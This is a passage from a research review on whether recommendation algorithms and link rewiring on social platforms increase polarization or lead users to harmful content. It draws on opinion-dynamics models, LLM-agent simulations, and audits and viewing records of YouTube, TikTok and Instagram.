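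The proposed remedy, a small change to the platform's goal, greatly reduced the rise in polarization in experiments and increased disagreement by at most 5%.

### Consensus can spread a harmful view

In this model, two-way links never change the average opinion. If Ben's −1 represents the belief that a vaccine causes infertility, linking him with Ana weakens that belief to −1/3 but also moves Ana from +1 to +1/3. Both changes improve the index equally.

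Two-way links caused the same problem for crossing times. A platform that wants to reduce belief in something harmful needs a different goal, such as moving the average opinion. Sun and colleagues treat minimizing a weighted average of opinions as a separate problem.

### If contact sometimes repels

None of these studies observed anyone's opinion after a new link appeared. Their models describe attitudes, which are the fourth stage, but the results are calculated scores, so they provide evidence only about the first stage.

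The calculation also assumes its most important result, that hearing from someone can only pull a person closer to their view, because it treats every expressed opinion as an average with positive weights. *Opinion dynamics*, a review by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), lists this kind of attraction as one of several mechanisms of opinion change, alongside distancing, in which people move away from views they encounter.

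*Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (Araújo, 2026) calculates what happens if both attraction and repulsion occur. "Multiplex" means that the simulated people influence each other through two layers, in person with those nearby and through a platform. The platform gives each person ten slots for other people's content and keeps replacing the people in them. Online, people move toward views less than 0.3 from their own, are unaffected by views between 0.3 and 0.9 away, and move away from views at least 0.9 away. In-person contact only draws people closer, and only if their views are already similar.

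Suppose Ana's opinion is +0.5 and Ben's is −0.5. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, adding a link between them moves their opinions to +0.17 and −0.17. Under Araújo's online rule, the same link pushes them outwards to +1 and −1 because they start 1.0 apart. Polarization therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.06 in the Friedkin-Johnsen model but rises to 2 under Araújo's rule.

Araújo compared three platforms. The neutral platform chooses people without regard to their opinions, the similarity-based platform prefers people with similar opinions, and the controversy-seeking platform prefers people whose opinions are about 0.8 away from the user's. Without repulsion, the neutral platform helped. In a population where people rarely moved around, its random online links merged about seven frozen opinion clusters into three or four. The similarity-based platform preserved the divisions. With repulsion on and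 60% of influence coming through the platform, the order reversed.

| Platform | Share of feed from the other side when two camps stand at ±0.6 | Final variance of opinions (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 0.98 |
| Controversy-seeking | 99.8% | 0.89 |
| Similarity-based | 0.8% | 0.66 |

The controversy-seeking platform drives people apart fastest at first, but slows sharply as the camps near the extremes. Once the camps pass ±0.8, the gap between opponents is further from the opinion gap the platform favors than the gap between like-minded people is, so it shows people less of the other side than the neutral platform does. The similarity-based platform delays polarization by hiding opponents, but doesn't prevent it. In a simplified calculation, the two camps take about 2 units of time to go from ±0.6 to ±1 on the neutral platform and about 850 on the similarity-based one, far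 longer than the 80 units the simulation ran.

The neutral platform remained the most polarizing when Araújo varied the strength of repulsion, the number of slots, the speed of replacement and the size of the population. But none of the settings came from data on real people, and the model assumes that people are influenced by whatever they see.

Repulsion would be especially damaging for Zhu and colleagues' algorithm, which looks for pairs with the largest gap in opinions, because these are the most likely to repel each other. Links between people who differ only moderately would be safer, but the index ranks them low.

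### The case for the attraction model

Chitra and Musco argue that the Friedkin-Johnsen model is more realistic than the earlier DeGroot model, in which everyone in a connected network ends up with the same opinion. The fixed inner opinions in the Friedkin-Johnsen model allow for the lasting influence of background and beliefs. The model is also simple enough for proofs, which let Chitra and Musco show that a platform might raise polarization without intending to. Sun and colleagues cite a study that used a modified version to analyse the Paris climate agreement negotiations. Musco and colleagues leave other models of influence to future work, as do Rácz and Rigobon.

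A better defence is that the evidence for repulsion is weak, as Araújo acknowledges. Controlled experiments by Takács and colleagues found little sign that people move away from views they disagree with. A study that followed people over time did find support for repulsion, but it was about teenagers' taste in clothes. Field experiments have had mixed results. In a 2018 experiment by Bail and colleagues, Republicans became more conservative after a month of exposure to liberal content, while in other experiments exposure to opposing views reduced hostility or made little difference.

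This defence works better for ordinary links than for those the algorithms select. Even if most contact brings people's opinions closer together, the outcome of a recommendation depends on how people respond to those they disagree with most.

The perception gap avoids this problem because it measures what people see without predicting how they will respond. Before Ana and Ben are linked, each sees only their own opinion, and the gap is 2. Afterwards, each sees an average of 0, which matches the network as a whole, so the gap is 0 even if neither changes their mind. Gehlot and colleagues also show that better-connected networks limit how large the gap can become, whatever opinions people hold, while strong community structure makes networks more vulnerable to large gaps. But the measure doesn't show whether an accurate picture of other people's opinions makes anyone less extreme.

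Araújo proposes a way to test which model applies. Researchers could measure how far a view can be from a person's own before that person rejects it, then expose people to opposing views. If the repulsion model is right, people who accept only a narrow range of views should move away from the opposing views, and those who accept a wide range should move closer to them.

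## Simulations in which users respond to new links

Most of the opinion models described so far add links once and then keep the network fixed while opinions settle. On a real platform, Ana may unfollow Ben a week after a recommendation connects them, or the recommender may respond to the new link by suggesting Ben's friends too. Simulations can include these reactions. Each artificial user, or agent, has rules for following, unfollowing and changing opinion. The program applies these rules repeatedly, and each round starts with the network the previous round produced.

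Suppose Ana follows ten people, one of them an opponent whom the platform deliberately suggested. Each time Ana accepts a new recommendation, one of her existing ten links disappears at random. The link to the opponent has a 90% chance of surviving one round but only a 12% chance of surviving twenty. Unless the platform keeps suggesting opponents, its ordinary suggestions soon undo the rewiring, and a graph score computed just after the rewiring would not reflect this.

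The results are only predictions about real people, though they may look like evidence about all four stages because simulated users can also change what they watch and change their minds.

### Recommending friends of friends

"People you may know" suggestions favour pairs of users with many contacts in common. Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021), in *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, simulated this rule and found that it produces networks in which opinions easily polarize. This happens even if nobody in the model avoids disagreement, because friends of friends tend to belong to the same circle already. When they simulated populations in which some people move towards the opponents they meet and others move away, connecting people with few shared contacts moderated opinions. This result is more hopeful for bridging links than Araújo's, in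 which the platform that ignored opinions polarized people most once the model included repulsion.

*Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to recommenders that also match people by opinion. In each round, every user accepts one recommended contact and drops an existing one at random. The recommender gives weight ρ to similar opinions and the remaining weight to shared contacts. An exponent controls how selective each part is. A candidate who shares four contacts with the user is about four times as likely to be recommended as one who shares a single contact when the exponent is 1, and about 64 times as likely when it is 3.

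Once everybody has rewired, all opinions change together:

$$x_i \leftarrow 0.99\,x_i + 0.1 \times \mathrm{average\ of\ } \tanh(0.3\,x_j) \mathrm{\ over\ contacts\ } j$$

The tanh function levels off, so a very extreme contact has little more influence than a fairly extreme one. Opinions slowly fade to zero without contacts and settle between −10 and 10 with them.

Dantas Franco and colleagues averaged 50 runs for each setting. When recommendations were only weakly selective, the network stayed connected and everyone ended up agreeing. Strongly selective recommendations produced opposing camps whatever the value of ρ. The network split into two camps of about the same size if opinion similarity had more weight, and into one large majority and many small, isolated communities if shared contacts had more weight. *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (2026) reports similar fragmentation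 in an adaptive voter model, where people who disagree with a contact either copy that contact's opinion or replace the contact. Networks broke into many more pieces when the replacement had to be a friend of a friend than when it could be any like-minded person.

In Dantas Franco and colleagues' model, a population that fully agrees holds an extreme opinion. Solving their equation for this case gives about +9.95 or −9.95, almost the maximum, yet polarization is zero because everyone holds the same opinion. Two camps that stay in contact hold milder opinions, about +5.6 and −5.6 if a fifth of each person's contacts belong to the other camp. A platform that judged its recommender only by the spread of opinions would prefer full agreement.

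They found the least extreme opinions when the recommender matched people strongly by opinion but also gave a quarter to half of the weight to shared contacts, with an exponent below 0.4. They conclude that shared contacts can counteract the effects of matching by opinion. However, an exponent of 0 would make the shared-contacts part of the recommendation purely random, and exponents below 0.4 are close to that, so the benefit may come largely from suggesting people almost at random.

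### Networks that already lean one way

In *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization*, Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2021) varied how often people in the starting network shared their community's opinion and how separate the communities were. Each network had 400 users and about 5,500 links. When a user accepted a recommendation, the new link replaced a random old one. The recommender stopped once the number of recommendations reached 40% of the number of links, and opinions then continued to change without it. For each setting, they compared 500 runs with a recommender to runs without one.

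They represented opinions as numbers from 0 to 1 and used two very different rules for updating them. Under the bounded confidence rule, a person moves a fifth of the way towards a contact whose opinion is less than 0.2 away and ignores everyone else. Someone at 0.5 who meets a contact at 0.6 moves to 0.52, but a contact at 0.8 has no effect.

The other rule represents learning about a fact, such as whether a new drug beats an old one that works half the time. People who believe in the new drug try it on 15 patients and share the results. Suppose someone who thinks the new drug has a 40% chance of being better hears that it worked for ten of a contact's 15 patients. Because the assumed advantage is tiny, their estimate rises only to 42%. Doubters don't try the drug, so a doubter who follows only other doubters never gets new evidence about it.

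Under both rules, recommenders strengthened echo chambers if the network began with strong homophily and many links between communities. If the communities were already separate, recommenders had little effect, and some mixed the communities. The increases could be small. With a recommender based on random walks, the correlation between people's opinions and their contacts' average opinion rose by 0.08 under bounded confidence and 0.02 under the drug rule. With 500 runs, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

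The random-walk controversy score rose more, by 0.13 under both rules. A recommender based on directly shared contacts slightly lowered that score in most networks. This seems to conflict with Santos and colleagues' result, but the two studies used different opinion rules and measures.

How users unfollowed mattered far more than which recommender they had. When users tended to drop the contacts they disagreed with most, instead of dropping one at random, the increase in correlation went from 0.08 to 0.76 under bounded confidence and from 0.02 to 0.42 under the drug rule. The recommender wasn't responsible for most of the larger increases. They are measured against runs in which nobody unfollowed anyone, so they include the effect of selective unfollowing.

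Cinus and colleagues also simulated three remedies and concluded that recommending people with different opinions might reduce echo chambers and polarization. Under bounded confidence, however, contacts whose opinions differ by more than 0.2 ignore each other, so a link between them can improve both scores without changing either person's opinion.

### When a different opinion rule reverses the answer

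Mäs and Bischofberger found that whether personalization polarizes people depends largely on the opinion model, according to *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions*. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, for example, a new link can never raise the sum of polarization and disagreement. Under other plausible rules, links between opponents have the opposite effect.

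*How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* models people who tend to copy their own group and do the opposite of the other. With the pull towards one's own group set at 0.7 and the push away from the other at 0.5, a network of mostly like-minded links ended close to consensus, with about 90% of both groups adopting the same position. In a neutral network, where cross-group links were as common as chance would produce, about 80% of each group agreed. A network with slightly more cross-group links than that ended with one group almost entirely for the position and the other almost entirely against it.

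*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes another simulation, which varied biased assimilation, the tendency to give more weight to opinions close to one's own. Without this bias, some recommenders reduced polarization and others slightly increased it. With a strong bias, polarization always rose, but it rose less with any of the recommenders than in a network whose links never changed. The recommenders often introduced people to a wider range of contacts than they already had.

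Under most of the rules used in simulations, people separate into groups when users or the recommender strongly select for similarity. Results vary much more when a platform deliberately connects opponents, because they depend on whether people move towards the other side, move away from it or ignore it. The researcher chooses this response before the simulation starts.

Most of these models also keep the recommender's formula fixed. In a field experiment described later, the recommender learned from the intervention.

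### Preferences that follow the recommendations

*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) simulates changes in users' tastes instead of changes in links. Its recommender never suggests anything harmful, but users can reject its suggestion and find harmful items elsewhere. Unusually, the study counts consumption outside the platform's recommendations, which is what the third stage is about.

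In each round, the user either accepts a suggestion or picks something from the whole catalogue, with better-liked items more likely in both cases. The chance of a harmful choice is therefore

$$p_{\mathrm{harm}} = (1 - p_{\mathrm{click}}) \times \mathrm{share\ of\ harmful\ items\ among\ the\ user's\ own\ picks}$$

If users accept 80% of suggestions and 30% of their own picks are harmful, 6% of all their choices are harmful. Raising acceptance to 90% halves that share to 3%. Chee and colleagues prove that if tastes never change, the list with the most clickable items also minimizes harm. In that case, adding a penalty for harm to the recommender's objective makes no difference, however large the penalty.

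In the full model, tastes change because each choice pulls the user's profile towards the chosen item. Suppose the most clickable suggestions are thrillers that resemble very violent films. Acceptance might reach 90%, but if users come to like violence and 70% of their own picks become harmful, harmful choices make up 7% of the total, more than at the start. Optimising for current tastes alone doesn't account for this change. Chee and colleagues prove that even repeatedly updating the tastes and choosing the best list for them can do worse than the best policy by an arbitrarily large margin.

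One method calculates how a small change in recommendations would alter the tastes that users eventually settle into. Simulations tested it on five film genres, each with 100 users and 100 films, using profiles estimated from real ratings. A film counted as harmful if its IMDb parental guide rated any category, such as violence or profanity, as severe. With the new method, harmful films made up 3.4% to 5.5% of choices, depending on the genre, compared with 4.0% to 7.1% for a recommender that assumed fixed tastes. Users also accepted more of the new method's suggestions.

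The size of this benefit depends on how strongly harmless and harmful films are assumed to change a user's taste. In their main tests, Chee and colleagues assumed that a harmless film had twice the effect of a harmful one. When they made harmful films more influential, all the recommenders did worse and the new method's advantage shrank. The ratings gave them starting profiles but no evidence of how watching a film changes a person's taste.

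### Groups that form again

Users can also react when links are removed. *Control of Harmful Information Spreading on Adaptive Higher-Order Networks via Group Dissolution* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) simulates a platform that breaks up groups in which harmful information circulates. The main model has 10,000 people in 16,000 overlapping groups of three. Each person either spreads the information or doesn't, and spreaders lose interest at a constant rate. When the platform dissolves a group, one of the group's spreaders immediately forms a new group with two other people.

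If the information spread slowly, dissolving groups more often increased the number of spreaders, but only up to a critical rate of dissolution. Above that rate, the number suddenly fell to zero. If the information spread somewhat faster, dissolving groups more often always increased the number of spreaders.

The rules of infection suggest why. Two spreaders in a group convert the third member about seven times as fast as one spreader would, and breaking up the group removes this combined effect. A group of three spreaders has nobody left to convert, but breaking it up sends one of them to two new people. Groups of three spreaders become more common as the information spreads, so dissolving them does more damage.

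More aggressively dissolving groups with several spreaders widened the range of conditions in which the policy could end the spread, but made matters worse outside that range. The policy also worked less well when spreaders preferred to regroup with other spreaders.

Liu and colleagues found similar results on a network based on contacts at a high school, which they enlarged twentyfold to 6,484 people. But these were face-to-face contacts, so the test doesn't show how online groups reorganize. The model also replaces every dissolved group at once, partly to keep the mathematics manageable. This means the platform can never reduce the number of groups, although having fewer groups may be the main benefit of dissolving them in practice.

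### Simulated users that read and write posts

All the models described so far reduce a conversation to numbers. Newer simulations use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to imitate users. The program gives the language model a short description of a person and some posts, and the model predicts what that person would do.

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) created 500 such agents with backgrounds drawn from a US election survey. In each of 10,000 steps, an agent could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. Each feed contained five posts from accounts the agent followed and five from other accounts, with heavily reposted material favoured. The researchers ran the simulation five times for the basic platform and five times for each of six changes to it. The first four changes affected only the five posts from other accounts.

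| Change | Followers of the most-followed agent | Other main result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | About 8% of follow links cross party lines |
| Show posts in order of time | 56 | Extreme agents gain more influence |
| Favour posts with few reposts | 132 | No measurable effect on party divisions |
| Favour posts from the other party | 188 | Little change |
| Favour empathetic, reasoned posts | 168 | About 13% of links cross party lines |
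| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | Agents follow and repost slightly more |
| Hide user biographies | 192 | Little change |

The fourth result matters most for proposals to connect political opponents. Agents saw more posts from the other party but kept engaging with their own side, so the extra exposure barely changed whom they followed. Favouring empathetic and reasoned posts worked better, weakening the link between extremity and influence, although attention became slightly more concentrated.

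Even that improvement is uncertain, because the average segregation under this change was the same as in the least segregated of the five runs without any change. Larooij and Törnberg describe their results as upper limits because they applied each change more forcefully than a company would. They are upper limits only if real people respond no more strongly than the agents do.

They also argue that the problems stem from how reposting builds networks, because the problems appear without any complex algorithm. But their basic platform favours popular posts, so it still involves some algorithmic selection. Better evidence for their argument is that party segregation persisted when the posts from other accounts appeared in chronological order.

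### New links compared with extra posts

A platform can introduce two people by linking them permanently or by showing one of them a single post from the other. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using 100 agents in a debate about remote work. In each of 200 steps, one agent wrote a post, and every agent that received it reconsidered its opinion, which was scored from −1 to 1.

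In the first version, the researchers added 200 links to a network of about 250 at the start. In the second, they left the links unchanged and showed each post to four extra people. In both versions, they chose people with many shared contacts, or people who were close in the network and held similar opinions.

Without recommendations, the final variance of opinions, which has a maximum of 1, averaged 0.64 over ten runs. Recommendations raised it by 0.05 to 0.12, and extra posts chosen partly by opinion raised it the most. Permanent links and extra posts had broadly similar effects.

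Part of the increase occurred because agents with recommendations received more posts. When the researchers stopped each run after the same number of posts had reached readers, the variance with recommendations was 0.68 to 0.72, so the increase was only 0.04 to 0.08.

The study tested ordinary recommenders that favoured similar users, so it provides no direct evidence against links chosen to connect opponents. In some tests, a very large number of recommendations produced less polarization than a moderate number, perhaps because they reached people with different views, but Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues did not test a recommender designed to do this. The agents also accepted every link and read every extra post, so the results do not show how often real users follow recommendations. Measuring that requires viewing records.

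### Searching for a better policy

*PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses simulation to search for policies instead of testing a fixed list. The program repeatedly chooses which posts to show to which agents, observes the reactions and learns which choices earn the highest reward. One version of the reward favours engagement between people with opposing views and penalizes toxic replies.

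In a simulated debate about anti-abortion laws, the share of interactions between opposing sides rose from 4% to 56%, while average toxicity fell from 0.056 to 0.039. The standard deviation of opinions barely changed, from 0.47 to 0.48. However, the average opinion shifted towards support for the laws, from 0.01 to 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1, although nothing in the reward encouraged this shift. A platform that adopted such a policy might move public opinion on abortion while trying only to encourage conversation.

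In another test, the program controlled how visible each user's posts were and reduced the share of misinformation from 40% to 24%. These gains show that the search can find policies that work on simulated agents. But a policy could succeed by exploiting habits that real people don't have, so its value depends on how realistic the agents are.

### How closely the agents resemble people

Huang and colleagues made the most direct comparison with real users. They trained a small language model on Twitter data and tested whether it could predict what people did, such as posting or reposting. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 61% for the same model before training and 36% for random choice. Accuracy varied widely, with standard deviations of 20 points or more. Other parts of the evaluation were weaker. A language model rated how natural the agents seemed, and the researchers compared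 the agents' changing opinions with the trend they expected from the news rather than with measured public opinion.

Predicting ordinary behaviour is also an incomplete test. An agent might correctly predict that someone will repost a friend's joke but incorrectly predict how that person would respond to a new contact from the opposing side.

Larooij and Törnberg instead checked that their platform reproduced familiar features of social media, including partisan clusters and a small elite with most of the followers. The patterns were similar with two other language models, which shows that the results don't depend on one company's model. These checks are weaker evidence that the agents behave like people, because simple numerical rules can also produce partisan clusters. Larooij and Törnberg warn that such agents are hard to calibrate and may carry social biases from their training.

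Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues examined how their agents respond to individual messages. Some responses seem plausible. For example, disagreeing readers moved towards the writer by an average of 0.23 after reading a post, but by only 0.06 when the post included an added dismissive sentence. A purely numerical model would produce the same response to both versions.

Other responses could distort the results. After reading a message from the opposing side, agents moved further towards their own side in 27% to 40% of cases, depending on the language model. Even a more moderate message from their own side made them more extreme in 18% to 23% of cases. On remote work, two of the three models also tended to drift in opposite directions. If real users react against opponents less often than these agents do, as the experiments by Takács and colleagues suggest, the simulations will underestimate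 the benefits of bridging links.

Letting agents choose their contacts also affects the outcome when the agents are language models. In *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, agents discussing politics formed like-minded clusters without being told to. When the researchers used random or unchanging networks instead, one camp's opinion came to dominate. This resembles the result of Dantas Franco and colleagues' much simpler model, in which users polarize only when the recommender selects for similarity and otherwise come to agree on one side's view.

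A stricter test would be to simulate a field experiment before its results are known, then compare the predicted effect of the intervention with its effect on real users. Matching the results of older experiments would be weaker evidence, because the language model may have been trained on reports of them.

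## Whether recommendation links lead people to harmful content: audits and viewing records

Rewiring recommendation links will do little to reduce harm if most people reach harmful content through search, subscriptions or links on other sites. Researchers use audits and trace data to test whether people reach it through recommendations. Audits use automated or researcher-run accounts to record what a platform recommends, which is evidence about the second stage, what the platform shows people. Trace data record what real users watched, which is closer to the third stage, although most of these records cover only one platform. Both methods rely on labels to identify harmful content, so mistakes in the labels carry over into the results.

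### Labels for channels, outlets and posts

The labels in the YouTube rewiring experiments come largely from Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, who found candidate channels through published lists, keyword searches and links between channels. Two of the researchers looked at each new channel's most popular videos, watched at least five minutes, and assigned the channel to a community or to none. They agreed on 75.6% of channels and settled the rest by discussion. The final set had 84 Alt-right, 112 Alt-lite, 85 intellectual dark web and 68 ordinary media channels. The researchers reserved the Alt-right label for the most extreme channels, but labeled channels on the border between the Alt-lite and the intellectual dark web as Alt-lite.

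Labelling whole channels causes errors when a channel covers several subjects or changes over time. The Golden One, the fifth most viewed Alt-right channel, started out mostly with videos about working out and video games, and these count as Alt-right too. Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022), in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, scored the slant of individual videos and found that scores varied widely within moderate channels such as CNN and The Hill. They based each score on the people who tweeted a link to the video. If those people follow C well-known conservative accounts and L liberal ones, the video's slant is (C − L)/(C + L), which runs from −1 to 1. This measures who shares a video, and a video can be popular with one party without being harmful. When averaged by channel, the scores matched an established ranking very closely, but this doesn't show that the score of any single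 video is right.

Experts' lists of harmful channels also overlap little. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) merged three earlier lists into one of 322 "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalized. Only 77 were on more than one of the earlier lists. Joe Rogan's channel was on all three and accounted for 22% of the time that participants spent on alternative channels, so results for the whole category depend heavily on whether his channel is included.

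News outlets raise the same problem. NELA-GT, the article collection behind the news graphs, labels each article with its outlet's rating from organizations such as Media Bias/Fact Check. This method counts an accurate football report from an unreliable outlet as harmful and misses a false story in a reliable newspaper. Researchers also have to choose a cut-off score. Chen and colleagues, for example, required mainstream media to score above 60 with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites.

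Toxicity classifiers score individual pieces of text instead. Developers ask people to rate many comments for rudeness or hostility, then train a program to predict those ratings for new text. The score depends more on the text's wording than on its truth or consequences. A polite post claiming that a vaccine causes infertility can get a low score, while a post that quotes a slur to condemn it can get a high one.

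Such choices can decide whether an intervention seems to work at all, as they did for Fabbri and colleagues' algorithm.

### Accounts that follow the recommendations

In the audit by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, simulated viewers who started from Alt-lite channels seldom reached the Alt-right, and almost never through video recommendations. Even this low rate depends on confining the simulated viewers to the channels in the study, although more than 75% of the video recommendations from each group of channels led outside them. If one recommendation in five stayed inside, a viewer who was free to leave would remain among the studied channels for five steps in a row about once in 3,000 attempts. Fabbri and colleagues' graphs contain only videos from this crawl, so they also omit most of the links leading outside, which is probably another reason why their worst harmful runs lasted hundreds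 of videos.

The audit also used no watch history, so it couldn't detect personalization. Haroon and colleagues addressed this with 100,000 "sock puppets", automated browsers that each played 100 videos of one political slant for 30 seconds per video. The researchers then recorded each puppet's homepage and followed the top "up next" suggestion for 20 videos. The homepages leaned the same way as the watch histories, with a median slant of −0.25 for left-wing puppets and 0.29 for right-wing ones.

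Following the suggestions increased the bias moderately. The starting videos were spread evenly over five categories, from left to right, so 20% were right-wing. After 20 steps, right-wing puppets were getting 1.37 times that share, about 27%. The right-wing videos they saw also became slightly more extreme, with the average slant rising from 0.78 to 0.83.

The 2022 preprint described this as radicalization. The published version, *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023), reports no meaningful increase in ideological extremity. But it also reports that as the puppets followed more recommendations, a growing share came from extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic channels, especially for right-leaning puppets. This second result is more relevant to rewiring because political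 slant is a poor proxy for harm.

On TikTok, watching a video even briefly can affect which videos come next. For *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) ran 30 new accounts during the first week of January 2026. Half began by searching for expressions of distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and half by searching for help, such as "depression help". Each account then scrolled through 40 videos a day, while a language model identified those about mental health. Some accounts watched these for an extra 25 seconds, some skipped them after about seven seconds, and some watched every video for the same short time.

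Mental health videos made up about 45% of the daily feed for accounts that lingered on them, 11–13% for accounts that skipped them, and about 16–20% for accounts that treated all videos alike. The accounts' earlier searches hardly affected these shares but did affect the mix of supportive and harmful videos. Among accounts that lingered, those that had searched for help saw more supportive than harmful videos, while those whose searches had expressed distress saw more harmful than supportive ones. Accounts that had searched for help still saw some potentially harmful material, including videos about suicide or self-harm.

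Jamie and colleagues conclude that a single search has a lasting effect on the feed, but their experiment can't show this because every account searched for mental health. New users who never did so might also see such videos. The harm labels are also rough. On 100 videos that a person also labelled, the language model's F1 score for harmful content, which combines false alarms and missed cases, was 65%. If both kinds of error were equally common, about a third of the videos it flagged would be harmless. The largest harmful categories were "toxic positivity" and self-diagnosis, which are much milder than encouragement to self-harm.

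A journalist's test of Instagram in November 2026 had a more alarming result. In *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account*, Harrison Dupré (2026) describes opening a new account and searching for neutral terms such as "synagogue" and "rabbi". The results included hateful posts. Harrison Dupré opened some of them and scrolled through a handful of the accounts that posted them, without liking or following any. Antisemitic conspiracy theories appeared in the home feed within 20 minutes and filled it within an hour. Meta, Instagram's owner, replied that creating an account to engage with certain content doesn't represent "any genuine, legitimate use case".

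Meta's objection is partly fair, because the account showed interest in hateful posts. But a curious or shocked teenager might open the same posts, and the test shows how little interest can lead to recommendations of harmful content. Because the test used one account and had no comparison, it can't show how often this happens.

### Changing recommendations by adding to the watch history

Haroon and colleagues also tested a way for users to change their recommendations without the platform's cooperation. Their program, CenterTube, plays extra videos in the background while the user is away. It picks a left, centre or right video, checks how the homepage changes, and picks again. It chooses videos using reinforcement learning, with a reward that increases as the average slant of the homepage approaches zero.

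For left-wing puppets, 100 extra videos reduced the share of left-wing videos on the homepage from 51% to 37%. For right-wing puppets, the same number reduced the share of right-wing videos only from 45% to 42%, and with 25 extra videos, it rose slightly, to 46%. At the end of a 20-step trail of "up next" suggestions, the share of right-wing videos for right-wing puppets fell from 66% to 51%, while the share of left-wing videos for left-wing puppets stayed at about 71%.

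These puppets had watched only 100 videos beforehand, so the intervention doubled their history. Someone with years of viewing history might need to watch far more videos. The reward is also questionable, because a homepage split evenly between the far left and the far right has an average slant of zero. A version meant to reduce harm would need harm labels instead of slant.

### What real viewers watched

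Some viewing records seem to support the idea of a pathway. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tracked YouTube commenters. Of those who commented only on Alt-lite or intellectual dark web videos in 2017 and whom the researchers could still track a year later, about 12% had commented on an Alt-right video by then, compared with about 5% of those who had commented only on ordinary media channels. Roughly 40% of Alt-right commenters in 2018 had earlier commented only on videos from the two milder communities. Some people moved towards extreme channels, but comments don't show whether recommendations led them there.

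In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020) used the desktop browsing records of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019 to study how people reached videos on YouTube. They noted which page each person had open just before each video.

| Page before the video | Far-right videos | Left-leaning videos | Centrist videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another YouTube video | 36% | 40% | 32% |
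| Another website | 41% | 34% | 40% |
| YouTube homepage | 8% | 11% | 9% |
| Search | 6% | 10% | 14% |
| Channel or user page | 7% | 3% | 2% |
| Other YouTube pages | 2% | 2% | 3% |

Viewers were no more likely to reach far-right videos from an earlier video than they were to reach mainstream ones that way. Far-right videos were also no more common late in a session or in long sessions, when recommendations have had more chances to influence the viewer. People who mainly watched far-right channels on YouTube were about three times as likely as the average user to visit far-right news sites, which suggests that they already had these tastes when they came to YouTube.

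The table doesn't rule out a large role for recommendations. The homepage is a list of recommendations, so up to 44% of far-right views may have started with one. The records omit videos that play in background tabs, which could raise the figure.

Chen and colleagues could see which recommendations people ignored, which browsing records don't show, because 1,181 Americans installed a browser extension that saved the recommendations beside each video. From July to December 2020, 15% of participants watched something from an alternative channel and 6% from an extremist one. Only 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. Subscribers to at least one channel of the same type accounted for 93% of the views of alternative channels and 85% of the views of extremist ones. About half of the views in each category followed a visit to another site.

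They then counted "rabbit holes", using four conditions that became progressively stricter.

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| It led to a more extreme type of channel | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The viewer didn't subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The viewer subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

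Only 1.0% of participants followed such a recommendation to an extremist channel.

These records do confirm one assumption of the rewiring papers, that links between harmful videos are common. Alternative videos made up 48% of the suggestions beside other alternative videos, and extremist videos made up 41% of those beside other extremist videos. But few people see these links, because 97% of viewing took place on mainstream and other videos, where suggestions for alternative or extremist videos were very rare.

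### Replaying real histories

Neither method shows what a person would have watched without recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to fill this gap in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. For each of 125 real viewing histories, four logged-in bots first watched the same 60 videos from that history. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three each followed a different fixed rule, choosing the top "up next" video, a random sidebar video, or a random homepage video.

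Bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan content than the people they were compared with, the opposite of what we would expect if recommendations pushed people towards it. The gap was small for people who watched centrist news and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. Homepage suggestions were the most moderate. The results were similar for people with mostly far-left viewing histories.

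A second experiment measured how quickly recommendations changed after a viewer's habits changed. Bots with a far-right viewing history started watching the videos in a centrist viewer's history. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after the bots had watched 30 to 40 of these videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90.

Earlier recommendations partly shaped the real viewer's history, so the comparison doesn't isolate the viewer's own preferences. A suggestion list can also be more moderate than a person's own choices and still contain a lot of harmful content. If someone picks far-right videos half the time and they make up a quarter of the sidebar's suggestions, the sidebar is moderating by this test, although a platform could still lower that quarter. The bots went through months of viewing in two or three days, and the study covers only desktop viewing after YouTube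 changed its recommendations in 2019.

### The best case for each side

Researchers who rely on audits can point out that a small percentage of YouTube's users is still a large number of people. YouTube has about 250 million users in the United States. If 1% of them followed a recommendation to an extremist channel without subscribing to one, as in Chen and colleagues' sample, 2.5 million people would have done so in less than half a year. This estimate is crude, since 1% of the sample is only about a dozen people.

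The strict definition of a rabbit hole may also understate the recommender's influence. It excludes subscribers, but some of them may have found the channel through a recommendation, perhaps before 2019. People who subscribed to no extremist channel still accounted for 51% of the times someone followed a recommendation to an extremist video. Yesilada and Lewandowsky's *Systematic review* (2022) concludes that YouTube's recommendations can help lead people to problematic content.

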